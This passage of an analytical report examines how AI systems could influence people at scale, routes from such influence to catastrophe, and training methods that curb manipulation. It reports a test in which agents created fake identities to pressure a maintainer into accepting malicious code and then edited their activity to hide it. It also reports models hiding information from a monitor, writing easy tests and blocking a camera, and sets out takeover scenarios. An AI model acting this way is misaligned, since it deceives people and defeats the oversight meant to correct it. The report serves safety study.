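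Facebook could show its message to nearly everyone, so it had little to gain from being selective. Selection matters more when the order of events can change the outcome. In a case like one the sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978, 100 people are deciding whether to join a protest. One will go whatever happens, one will go if at least one other person does, one if at least two others do, and so on up to a person who needs 99. The first person goes, the second follows, and eventually all 100 join. If the person who needed one companion needs two instead, the protest stops at one person.

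A planner that knew everyone's threshold could start or stop the protest by slightly changing one person's mind. In practice it would probably fail, because the two crowds differ by only one step in one person's threshold, and predictions of individuals are nowhere near that accurate. A planner could have an excellent model of 99 of these people and still predict a crowd of 100 when only one person turns up.

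Real political action is somewhat like this. *How digital design shapes political participation*, a study of the British government's petition website, describes online mobilisations as heavy-tailed, meaning that a few grow enormously while most attract little support. The study examined what happened when the site began listing trending petitions on its home page.

A platform has better information than an outside campaign because it records which posts each person saw. Researchers have tried to use such records to model influence between people. *Using impression data to improve models of online social influence* describes a five-day simulation of social media with 287 participants, some of whom secretly ran four to eight accounts each. A planner could also start many small cascades and promote those that grew, instead of forecasting a whole cascade.

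### What people think others think

People often judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, which gives a coordinated system another way to influence them. Facebook's reminder worked only when it showed people that their friends had voted. A planner could make a minority opinion look common by showing the same claim from several apparently unrelated people.

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, January 2026) that an operator could do this with fake people. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled accounts that have lasting identities and memories, work towards shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to responses as they arrive, need little human oversight and can operate on several platforms. Older networks of fake accounts often gave themselves away by posting the same text at the same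 time, whereas a swarm could give each account its own slang, interests and schedule.

The article mixes observations with forecasts, and calls its routes to harm "conditional claims".

| Subject | What has been observed | What the article forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Elections | Deepfakes in 2024 campaigns, including in Taiwan, India and the United States | Persistent manipulation that adapts to voters |
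| Persuasion | Language models changed deep-seated beliefs in laboratory studies | Swarms shift public opinion by faking agreement across rival groups |
| Coordination | Software agents with memory and planning can work together | One operator runs thousands of convincing personas |
| Training data | A pro-Kremlin network copied articles across hundreds of websites with few human readers | False stories become part of future language models |
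| Institutions | Public trust has fallen | Coordinated doubt makes people accept postponed elections or emergency rule |

In the article's main historical case, the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, 1 per cent of users saw 70 per cent of the material, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues think AI could remove the limits on cost and speed that held back such human-run operations. Lower costs would lead to more posts, but would not by themselves get more people to read them.

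The forecast that AI swarms may run "millions of micro-A/B tests" is plausible if the tests measure clicks, but not if they measure small changes of opinion. Detecting an effect as large as the one X's algorithm had on policy opinions takes about 2,200 people per test, so a million tests on separate people would need 2.2 billion people. A swarm could reuse people only if the effects of one test wore off before the next.

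Such an illusion does most damage when people take repeated opinions for independent evidence. If 101 people each have a 60 per cent chance of being right about a yes-or-no question, and judge independently, the majority will be right about 98 per cent of the time, but this falls to 60 per cent if they all repeat the same source. Schroeder and colleagues mention a possible counter-trend, in which people who realise that many accounts are fake discount online agreement and rely more on established news outlets. That would weaken a swarm, but it would also make real agreement harder to recognise.

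A system that ran the feed would not need fake people. If 30 per cent of comments supported a policy, the system could show each reader ten real comments, eight of them in favour. Detectors of fake accounts would find nothing.

### What creators produce

A recommender can only show existing videos, but it can give people a reason to make new ones. Hardt and colleagues point out that performative power applies to creators as well as viewers, since creators may change the length, subject or description of their videos to rank higher. For example, a platform could reward channels whose videos are all alike because their audiences are easier to predict.

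This influence can reach people who never use the platform, if newspapers or musicians adapt their work to its ranking. What creators could earn elsewhere limits how far they will adapt. Suppose a channel earns £500 a month on one platform and could earn £400 on another. Its owner will accept up to £100 a month in extra cost or lost enjoyment to rank well on the first platform, and will leave if ranking well requires more. Without the rival, the limit would be £500. A creator whose followers won't move with them is closer to the £500 limit.

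### A few decision-makers

A population average can also hide the influence that matters most. Changing the minds of five judges on a nine-member court would hardly affect a national average but could change the law for everyone.

A planner that concentrated on so few people could hold long conversations with each of them and research them in detail. But it could not rely on its errors about individuals to cancel out, and it could lose a case by misreading a single judge. Decision-makers also have advisers, and people with opposing interests try to persuade them too.

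### Influence by honest deals

Damon Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that a system could gain influence over such people without deceiving anyone. Binder observes that it is easiest to persuade someone to do something that is in their interests, because the persuader can then present true evidence. A persuader may have little to offer a single person directly, but one who knows what many people want can arrange trades among them and take a share of the benefit, much as a financial market maker profits by standing between buyers and sellers.

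His example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democratic leader in the US Senate when the post carried little formal authority. Senators held committee seats largely by seniority, and many would have preferred other seats. Johnson treated all 203 seats as tradable and persuaded senators to exchange them. He also matched votes with campaign money and local projects. Many senators disliked and distrusted him but needed him for the next deal.

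An invented example shows why an intermediary matters. Senator A has a seat on the farm committee and wants defence, B has defence and wants finance, and C has finance and wants farming. No two of them can swap seats and both get what they want, but a three-way exchange satisfies everyone. Among 100 senators there are 323,400 possible three-way exchanges, far too many to search by hand. Binder expects that a sufficiently intelligent AI could search for deals on a much larger scale, use its share of the gains to obtain more information and access, and then find more deals.

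People might accept these deals even if they feared the result. Suppose each of 1,000 people can accept a deal worth 5 to them, and each deal makes the system slightly more powerful, which harms all 1,000 by 0.01 each. Each person does 4.99 better by accepting than by refusing, whatever the others do. But if everyone accepts, each person gains 5 and loses 10. Someone who refused alone would lose the deal and barely slow the system's rise.

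This is rational persuasion, so a rule against manipulation would not prevent it. Binder's claim that most persuasion already works this way is less well supported, because he doesn't measure it and acknowledges that Johnson also cajoled and harassed people. Johnson worked in a closed group that controlled scarce and valuable things. An AI system would need comparable access, and the parties would need to trust it to hold others to their promises. An honest deal that benefits both parties can still harm somebody else, as when two companies agree to keep prices high.

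### Competition, exit and exposure

Competition could limit all these forms of influence. In one of the models by Hardt and colleagues, two firms offering equivalent services are enough to reduce each firm's performative power to zero, because users go to whichever treats them better. The model assumes that users can tell which firm treats them better and can switch freely. Social media users who switch may have to leave friends behind. They may also not realize they have a reason to switch, since most participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment noticed no effect from their reordered feeds. Influence can also weaken competition by making users more attached to a system and less attracted to the alternatives.

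Schroeder and colleagues consider a mass departure from social media unlikely because the platforms are so much a part of daily life. If users began to leave, the companies would have a financial reason to act against swarms, though perhaps only enough to keep people from leaving. Fake accounts also inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue.

Competition between AI systems might work like competition between market makers, who must accept smaller shares when rivals offer better terms. Binder suggests that a person's own AI might compare offers and negotiate for them. He doubts that the competition would stay even, because a system that found slightly better deals could use the proceeds to improve its position further. Hardt and colleagues find a related weakness in their own model, in which the performative power of competing firms adds up to that of a monopoly if they collude.

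Opposing messages can cancel out much of an influence campaign, for example if both parties in an election have equally good chatbots and equal audiences. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the chatbots would then have considerable power, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. If a supplier's model moved voters 3 points toward one side and 2.5 toward the other, the supplier would have caused a net shift of half a point toward the first side. Schroeder and colleagues add that honest groups cannot simply answer a malicious swarm with one of their own, since they would refuse to use impersonation and deceit.

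The risk of public exposure also discourages large campaigns. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) reports an experiment in the United States and Britain in which people imagined a campaigner or an AI chatbot contacting them about a political issue. It found penalties both for trying to persuade people and for using AI. Reactions to an imagined contact may not predict what people would do after a real one. Schroeder and colleagues say some operators may even welcome discovery, because news of a fake campaign can make people doubt genuine speech as well.

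The chance of discovery grows with the number of people targeted. If each target had a one in 100,000 chance of noticing and reporting the attempt, a campaign aimed at a million people would almost certainly be discovered, while one aimed at 50 officials would have a 0.05 per cent chance of discovery. Officials are probably more alert, since people constantly lobby them and journalists watch who does. If each official had a one in 100 chance of noticing and reporting the attempt, the chance of discovery for all 50 would be about 40 per cent.

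## How influence at scale could become catastrophic

AI researchers use "catastrophe" to mean events such as a nuclear war or a permanent loss of human control over the future. A system that moves public opinion by a few points can decide a close election, but that is much less serious and much easier to undo, because voters get another chance a few years later. Influence over large populations could help cause a catastrophe in four ways, which differ in who is seeking power and in whether the system does what its owner wants.

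| Route to catastrophe | Who seeks power | Does the system do what its owner wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Pursuing engagement has dangerous side effects | Nobody | It raises the number the owner chose |
| The owner uses the system to take or keep power | The owner | Yes |
| A misaligned system gains power over people | The system | No |
| People gradually hand over their judgement | Nobody in particular | Often |

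Perfect obedience would stop an AI system from taking power for itself, but it would also help an owner who wanted to take power.

### Side effects of engagement

If a feed's objective rewards angry reactions or compulsive use, a more capable system could find better ways to produce them. Enough people could become hostile or misinformed to change how their country votes and negotiates, and its leaders could then make worse decisions in a crisis. Some writers on AI safety argue that this is already happening in a mild form. They think YouTube's algorithm promotes material that angers and radicalises people, which raises international tension and therefore the risk of nuclear war. They concede that the increase may not be dramatic.

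The field experiments give this argument little support. They found little or no effect on hostility, and they mostly measured hostility between political parties, not between countries. The later steps are even harder to test. Suppose, for illustration, that feeds raise the chance of nuclear war from 0.5 to 0.505 per cent a year. That would mean one extra war every 20,000 years on average. The increase might be worth preventing, given how many people would die in such a war, but nobody could detect it. Feeds might also reduce the risk by an equally small amount by making people in rival countries more familiar with each other, and nobody could detect that either.

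*What failure looks like* (2019), an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a version of this problem that extends well beyond feeds. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, or build a model of Bob and use it to search for an effective message. Someone who wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice cannot do this, because no quick measurement shows whether he decided well. It is therefore easier to use machine learning to persuade people than to help them judge well. Christiano expects similar gaps elsewhere. Police could reduce reported crime by suppressing complaints, and investors who want to improve the world could end up surrounded by advisers who only convince them that they have.

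At first, people notice such failures and choose better measures, as Facebook did when it cut the weight of reshares. In Christiano's scenario, catastrophe follows if this repair work becomes too complex for people and they automate it too, using measures with the same fault. This step is the least certain. So far, companies have corrected only failures that people could see and describe, but more capable AI might help them find the rest. The essay gives a plausible mechanism but no estimate of when people would lose the ability to correct these failures.

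Chatbots provide some direct evidence of damaged judgement. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic. To protect users' privacy, Claude models read the conversations and rated their *disempowerment potential*, the risk that a conversation would distort someone's beliefs, replace their moral judgement with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values.

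| What the ratings found | Conversations per million |
|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 760 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 480 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their values | 180 |
| Signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for example in an acute crisis | about 3,000 |

In some of the severe cases, Claude told users that relatives or intelligence services were watching them, or that they were prophets. It usually endorsed something the user already suspected rather than inventing the idea, and the user then built on the endorsement. Some people ended relationships or sent confrontational messages as a result. Most of those who had adopted distorted beliefs expressed no regret.

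At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, a figure the researchers assume to give a sense of scale, would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential to distort beliefs. The estimate is rough. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels. If the rater wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, these errors would make up about two thirds of the severe cases. The study also had no comparison group, so it does not show how many of these users would have reached the same beliefs without Claude.

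Even if the rates are accurate, they describe thousands of private delusions with no common direction. A political catastrophe would require many people to be wrong in the same way, or a few powerful people to be wrong at a bad moment. Conversation can also correct people's judgement. Linch cites an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) in which talking to GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent, and the effect was still present two months later.

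### An owner who wants power

An owner with political ambitions, such as a chief executive or a government that controls the company, could use the system to push many people in the same direction. They could promote allies, bury criticism and identify people likely to organise against them. If this helped them win office or weaken the courts, they could use their new power to protect their control of the system. The extreme case is an *AI-enabled coup*, in which a small group uses AI to seize control of a state.

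Until now, every ruler has needed the cooperation of many people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that even totalitarian states have needed people to staff their security forces. Those people can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow the government. A ruler with a highly persuasive AI system could try to win them over, while one with automated surveillance and autonomous weapons would need fewer of them. Persuasion would therefore matter most while a ruler still needed human soldiers and officials. Afterwards it could still help prevent resistance. A feed could hide from each opponent how many other opponents there were, and a protest may never start if people will join only when they see others joining.

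Automation would also make a plot easier to keep secret. Suppose 30 employees have to know that their company is manipulating its feed, and each has a 5 per cent chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is about 21 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and only three people have to know, that chance rises to 86 per cent.

Companies and states have tried to influence whole populations before. Kulveit and colleagues mention the tobacco industry, which spent decades using its money to shape public policy and attitudes to smoking, and states that have used their control over information to justify harming their citizens. People planned these efforts without an AI system to predict how each person would respond. An experiment found that X's algorithm moved some users' opinions in a conservative direction, but it did not show that anyone had intended this.

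The hardest step is turning favourable opinion into lasting control. An owner who wins one election by manipulation has to win the next one too, while judges, generals and rival companies try to prevent it. Replacing people who might refuse orders with AI would remove some of these obstacles, but also the people who could restrain the AI. If the system had goals of its own, it could then take control from its owner.

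### A system with its own goals

A *misaligned* system pursues goals that its developer did not intend. Many accounts of this danger describe a rapid takeover. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) counts Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) among them. Christiano instead describes a process that is mostly slow and ends abruptly.

The danger begins in training, which tests a huge number of policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that sought influence for its own sake would score well, because doing a task well is a good way to gain responsibility. If developers then give more responsibility to systems that seem trustworthy, an untrustworthy system's best strategy is to seem trustworthy. Such systems could make money for their owners, advise officials and help people feel happy, while doing little obvious harm for a long time.

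Eventually society would depend on AI systems so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. Christiano thinks the failure would probably come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when recovery was already difficult. The systems would then gain more by securing their influence than by continuing to cooperate. Automated forces might ignore an order from military leaders.

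Whether training would produce such systems is disputed. Influence is useful for many goals, while the developer intends one specific goal, so policies that seek influence may be more common than policies that do what the developer wants. But training changes a system gradually, so the system may already be doing roughly the right thing before it is capable enough for influence-seeking to improve its score. Christiano says he doesn't know how often the problem would arise, though he finds it very plausible that it would arise by default.

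A misaligned system might use persuasion to recruit people for work it could not do itself, deceive its inspectors, and reassure anyone thinking of switching it off. It might need to persuade only a few people with the right access, rather than the wider public.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a small example of deception in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in which AI agents had to solve a cybersecurity challenge on a simulated network. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. Investigators counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

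In the most serious case, a Mythos 5 agent tried to insert malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. A human maintainer had to approve the change, so the agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the change in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer refused. The agent also sent files and messages to other people to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code. One recipient suspected a trick and opened the code in an isolated environment.

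One agent also left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, along with instructions for using accounts it had created. Later agents found and used them.

The agents were trying to finish an assigned task, so the incident is not evidence that they wanted power. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse, and it had not told them to leave real people alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not solve the challenge within the intended limits. But agents sometimes behaved this way even when they had the instructions they needed. AISI could not establish when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. The incident does show that an agent can resort to deceiving people when it runs into difficulty, without anyone asking it to. The deception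 failed, but AISI considers that in several cases it came close to succeeding and failed because somebody was vigilant.

A takeover would require many more steps than this. The system would need lasting goals that it pursued across tasks, and it would have to hide them from developers who were looking for them. No one has observed a deployed system doing both while gaining power over society.

### Gradual loss of control

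Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control without any person or machine trying to take it. Companies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also need people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence matters more and is easy to overlook because it has always existed. Pay for labour has stayed near 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 per cent of it. If AI systems did most of the work, people would lose both their wages and much of their bargaining power. Governments funded by oil revenue tend to be less responsive to their citizens, and a government funded by taxes from AI companies might be too.

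In the milder outcome, people remain wealthy but no longer decide much. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until many cannot afford basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could end in human extinction.

Influence at scale could become catastrophic mainly through culture. In the past, only people could pass on an ideology, so one that ruined its followers lost its means of spreading. AI systems could keep spreading it even after it had done enormous damage. People would also get more of their news and advice through AI systems, while the companies that profited from replacing workers would have more money to spend on shaping opinion about automation.

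Attempts to protect people in one area might weaken them in another. If a government taxed AI companies and paid an income to everyone who had lost their job, those people would depend on the government for money, and it would no longer depend on their taxes. If the government regulated AI-made culture to protect people from manipulation, it would gain power over what they could say to each other.

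*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and spread over many agents, without a single defining event. Its worked example is also economic, with AI displacing workers who can then no longer afford to live. In both accounts, lost work is the main cause. Persuasion makes the loss of control harder to notice and organise against.

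Some users in the Claude conversations handed over their side of a romance, asking what to write at every stage and sending Claude's text word for word. The researchers describe about 50 instances of people sending messages that Claude had drafted or coached, which many of them regretted. The summaries include the phrase "it wasn't me". Moderate or severe disempowerment potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of use. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, such cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say whether this was because of new models, a different mix of users or a greater willingness to confide.

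People can rely on a machine without losing control. As the same researchers note, someone who navigates by GPS and has forgotten how to steer by the stars still decides where to go. There is a large gap between a person letting a chatbot write a love letter and a parliament being unable to overrule its AI advisers. Sharma and colleagues suggest a possible stage in between, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone, even though the results reflect human values less well. They do not measure whether this happens.

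The whole process could continue only if people didn't use their political power while they still had it. Retired people do little paid work, yet democracies spend a great deal on them, partly because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues reply that any company or country that kept people in charge would fall behind its competitors, and that growing prosperity could hide the change until late in the process. This argument is convincing for a single company in a competitive market but less so for a group of powerful states, which could agree on limits if their citizens demanded them, though they would have to trust each other to comply.

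### When everyone relies on the same system

Propaganda and bad advice are old problems, but a widely used AI system can bring the same fault to everyone at once. Suppose 1,000 institutions each rely on an adviser with a 1 per cent chance of making a grave error in any year. If the advisers err independently, about ten institutions fail each year, and the chance that even 50 fail in one year is negligible. If all 1,000 rely on the same model and it makes the same error everywhere, they all fail together in one year out of 100, on average, and none fail in the other 99. The average is ten failures a year in both cases. But ten failing institutions can get help from the other 990, and no such help is available when all 1,000 fail at once. The long periods without failures would also make the shared adviser seem safer than the separate ones.

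Real systems would fall between these extremes, because different institutions ask different questions. A shared system is also quicker to repair, provided somebody notices the fault. OpenAI was able to begin restoring the earlier version of GPT-4o for everyone within days, which would be impossible with thousands of separate bad advisers.

Users are poor judges of some of these faults. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users showed signs of having adopted a false belief, but well below average when they showed signs of having acted against their values. A company that relied on ratings would learn about the messages people regretted sending but would count the false beliefs as successes. The comparison is limited because people who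 rate conversations may be unusual, and nobody knows how they would have rated a better reply.

Automated scoring does not necessarily reduce disempowering replies. Developers often train chatbots with a *preference model*, which predicts which replies people would prefer. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 test prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a preference model to select among them. Anthropic had trained this model to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting the highest-scoring replies left the rate of disempowering ones roughly unchanged, so the model did not filter them out, though it also lacked the strong bias towards them that user ratings would suggest.

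Unlike most technical faults, a system's influence on people can also change what voters, journalists and regulators believe about the system itself. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a feed buried complaints about itself simply because people who read them spent less time on the app, there would be less pressure to fix it. Officials who review an AI system's decisions may also need another AI system to explain those decisions, and if both run on the same model, the review may repeat the original mistake.

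This kind of concealment is unlikely to be complete. Relatives notice when someone changes, and rival companies and foreign governments have reasons to expose a fault. Experiments can also detect effects that people do not notice in themselves. But an experiment needs a comparison group that the system has not influenced, which becomes harder to find as more people use the system.

### How much depends on persuasion

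Nobody has observed any of these sequences in full, and there are good reasons to doubt that they will happen. Present feeds shift opinions only slightly, most of the effect of a single AI conversation fades, and few people reply to political chatbots. Each sequence also requires several uncertain steps to happen in order. If five steps each had a 30 per cent chance of following from the one before, the whole sequence would have a chance of about 0.2 per cent. Christiano writes that any precise scenario for catastrophe is highly unlikely. He is concerned that many different sequences could end in the same place, so the total risk could be much larger than the risk from any one of them. Nobody knows the probabilities needed to calculate that total.

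Another objection is that persuasion may matter far less than more direct kinds of power. An AI system that can break into a bank's computers doesn't need to persuade the manager, and a government with obedient autonomous weapons doesn't need popular support. Kulveit and colleagues' argument rests on AI doing people's jobs, so it would still work if AI were no more persuasive than the average person. Linch rates current AI as less persuasive than the typical professional persuader, while AI systems already write working software and attack code. If these abilities keep developing in that order, an AI system could do great harm through computers before it became especially good at influencing people.

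The maintainer incident suggests that the two kinds of power can also work together. The agent could write malicious code but needed a person's approval to get it into the project, so it tried to get that approval by deception. As automated defences improve, deceiving a person may become the easiest way around them. Linch adds that the ethical rules that limit researchers would not constrain a takeover attempt, so experiments may understate what AI systems could achieve by lying.

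Of the four routes, only the damage from engagement depends on influence at every stage, and it has the weakest link to catastrophe. An owner or a misaligned system would need to persuade other people to the extent that those people could still block its plans. If machines take over most policing, software review and government work, fewer people will be able to do so.

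## Limiting the incentive and the ability to manipulate

Developers can try to stop a system from manipulating people by training it so that it gains nothing from changing its users, or by measuring how users change and restricting the system accordingly. Governments can require either approach. The hardest case for all these safeguards is a system whose influence is slow, lawful at every step and visible only in population averages.

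### Shorter horizons

The simplest change is to make the objective give less weight to future rewards, either by lowering the discount factor or by ignoring rewards after a fixed number of steps. Carroll and colleagues point out that, during training, a system cannot carry out any form of influence that takes more steps than the horizon allows.

A cut-off also reduces the gain from shorter plans. If the objective in the earlier worked example counts only the next ten items, steering produces a net gain in clicks when 10 × 0.3*p* exceeds the initial loss of 0.2, which requires a *p* above about 0.07. As with a discount factor, a more capable successor could make the same limit unsafe, because at a *p* of 0.2 steering produces a net gain after only four later items.

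The drawback is a worse service, because the system also ignores slow harms, such as the engagement eventually lost to extra notifications. It still gains from clickbait and flattery, and it could still change its users slowly by accident. A company could also bring back the incentive to influence users by choosing between versions of the ranker based on return visits.

### Ignoring reward gained through the user

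*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) keeps the long horizon but gives a system no credit for reward it gains by changing the user. The paper calls part of the world *delicate* if designers cannot easily specify what it should be like and deliberate action can easily damage it. A person's political beliefs might be an example.

An ordinary objective scores an action by the reward that follows, including any reward that comes from changing the delicate state. A path-specific objective calculates the reward as if the delicate state had developed as it would after some default action:

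ordinary score = E[reward, given the action and the delicate state it produces]

path-specific score = E[reward, given the action and the delicate state the default would produce]

Suppose the default in the worked example is a matched item, which leaves the user's tastes unchanged. A steering item still earns 0.3 clicks immediately, but the objective values all later clicks as if the user still had broad tastes. At γ = 0.9, steering is then worth 0.3 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 4.8 and matching is worth 5.0, so matching scores higher no matter how likely the steering item is to change the user.

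The researchers give the example of an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long way round earns a reward of 1. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes them. An agent with a path-specific objective evaluates the push as if the person would still be blocking the way afterwards, so it goes the long way round. If the person falls in for some other reason, it takes the short way. A recommender trained like this would adapt to a user whose tastes had changed, but would gain nothing from causing the change.

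Farquhar and colleagues also tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news recommender. They treated users' tastes as delicate but not their loyalty to the site, since a site may fairly win loyalty through good service. For the default, they tried random recommendations, a slight drift towards each user's favourite topic, and no change. All three slowed the drift in tastes without a meaningful loss of accuracy, and each added less than 15 per cent to training time. Krueger and colleagues had proposed rotating learners between environments, but this slowed the drift only at first and eventually increased it.

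The simulated users' tastes still drifted with the path-specific objective, because users became more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations changed their tastes, and accurate ones changed them faster because they repeated the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a condition that the delicate state must be *stable*, meaning that side effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure but survives being used as a mallet. Political beliefs may be fairly stable, because people hear arguments from many directions. But if the posts someone finds most interesting would also radicalise them, a system with no incentive to radicalise anyone could still slowly do so.

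Experiments alone cannot measure the path-specific score beyond a single step, because they would need a person who had seen an item but whose tastes had developed as if they had not seen it. A developer has to calculate the score in a simulator, which brings back all the difficulties of predicting people. Someone also has to decide what counts as delicate. If loyalty doesn't, the system can still gain by making people attached to it, and users of companion chatbots can stay attached even as they benefit less from them.

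### Approval instead of later rewards

Another approach leaves long-term planning to an overseer. It is the subject of Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, a paper from Google DeepMind whose title stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". At each step, training maximises

immediate reward + overseer's approval

and ignores all later rewards. The approval is the overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be for the future, made without seeing what actually follows. The system can still learn long plans, but only if their steps look sensible to the overseer in advance.

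In one test, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash reviewed invented loan applications. It first summarised each application without the applicant's nationality, while a monitor penalised any mention of it. It then accepted or rejected the applicant using only that summary. The researchers arranged the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so 70 per cent of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of the summary. In one example, it described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and the monitor did not penalise this. With MONA, the reward for writing the summary did not depend on the later decision, and the model scored about as well as was possible without knowing the nationality.

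Two other experiments had similar results. In one, a model wrote both a program and the tests for it. Under ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were too easy. Its measured score was higher than that of a model trained with MONA, but its programs did worse on a separate set of good tests. In the other experiment, set in a simple grid world, an ordinary agent blocked a camera so that it could score twice, and a MONA agent did not.

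The loan test has the same structure as steering a user, since the first step prepares a situation that the second exploits. In the earlier astronomy example, an overseer could approve a video about finding constellations because it may lead to an interest in space. They would probably not approve a video that only made the viewer anxious and so more likely to return. But the overseer works for the company, and if they approved the video because they thought anxious users were good for business, training would reward recommending it. MONA guards against plans that the overseer does not understand, so it would not stop an owner who understands the plan and wants to manipulate people.

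The approval must also be independent of results. When the researchers based it on the decision that a fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary, the summaries again contained the hidden nationality. A feed company would find this rule hard to follow. It makes far too many recommendations for people to judge, so it would have to train another model to approve them, and the most convenient training data would be results, such as records of which items brought users back.

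MONA can also reduce performance. AlphaGo won a game against Lee Sedol after a move that top players first took for a blunder, and an overseer would probably have rated that move poorly. Farquhar and colleagues developed the method for systems whose strategies people can no longer follow, and they recommend better monitoring instead for today's systems. MONA also does not prevent harm that takes a single step, such as a flattering reply, and it leaves an incentive to mislead the overseer. An overseer who looked at one post at a time might approve every post in a slow campaign, because none would be objectionable by itself.

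### Forecasting and penalising preference shifts

Before anyone uses a new recommender, its developer could also try to predict how it would change people. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a method that starts from ordinary records of what users saw and chose.

A neural network reads a user's history and estimates their present tastes. An assumed formula turns these tastes into a prediction of the next choice:

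chance of choosing an item ∝ e^(β × how much the user likes it)

where β sets how consistently people choose what they like best. Training adjusts the network until the predicted choices match the real ones. The network therefore learns how tastes change without anyone observing them directly. To try out a new recommender, the researchers let it offer items to a simulated user, sample a choice, add both to the user's history and repeat. Averaging over many users gives a forecast for the population.

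They then compare the forecast with *safe shifts*, which are changes that the designers have some reason to trust. One candidate is no change from the user's initial tastes. Another is "natural" change, which they estimate by showing simulated users random items. The distance between the forecast and a safe shift is the sum, over all the items chosen, of

liking with the tastes the recommender produced − liking with the safe tastes

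Suppose a feed turns someone into a fan of angry political videos. Their liking for each video is now 0.9, but with their original tastes it would have been only 0.1. Judged by engagement alone, this would be a success, but the distance is 0.8 for each video.

The last step is to train a recommender on the sum of three scores, which measure how well its items match users' current, initial and natural tastes. Carroll and colleagues weighted the three equally.

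They tested the method on simulated users, because nobody can check an estimate of a real person's tastes against the truth. They represented tastes as directions on a circle, and all users started near 130 degrees. Users chose more predictably when their tastes were near 80 degrees, and much more predictably near 270, so a recommender could gain by shifting their tastes toward either direction. The table gives average scores over a whole interaction for recommenders that learned directly from these users.

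| Recommender | Liking with current tastes | With initial tastes | With natural tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender without a penalty earned the most engagement, but users judging by their original tastes would on balance have been indifferent to its choices. Adding the penalty made its choices much better by both safe standards and cut engagement by 30 per cent. The researchers call this reduction slight, though a company probably would not. Engagement with the penalised recommender was only about 8 per cent lower than with the ordinary myopic recommender, which is closer to what most platforms use.

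A real developer would have to rely on the learned user model. When the researchers used it for training, the penalised recommender did almost as well as before. The model was less reliable for detecting an unsafe recommender. For an unpenalised recommender trained in the same way, it estimated the sum of the three scores at 7.2, when the true figure was 3.4. It also predicted that users with natural tastes would like that recommender's choices (1.48), when they would actually have disliked them (−1.83). It still ranked the penalised recommender higher, so in this test it could be used to pick the safer of the two recommenders, but not to establish whether either was safe.

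Real people would be harder to predict. The simulated histories contained only ten choices each, so the test did not cover slow effects. A platform's records also depend on what its old ranker showed people, so a model trained on them can get cause and effect wrong. Carroll and colleagues hope that records from many different recommenders would help, but these would still be little guide to a system that wrote its own material. The method also assumes a formula for how people choose. In their tests, a moderately wrong formula did little damage and could be noticed because it predicted choices less well. A change of belief that did not affect what people clicked on would go unnoticed. A penalty only discourages changing people, so the system could still gain from a slow shift that brought in enough engagement.

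### Compared with whom?

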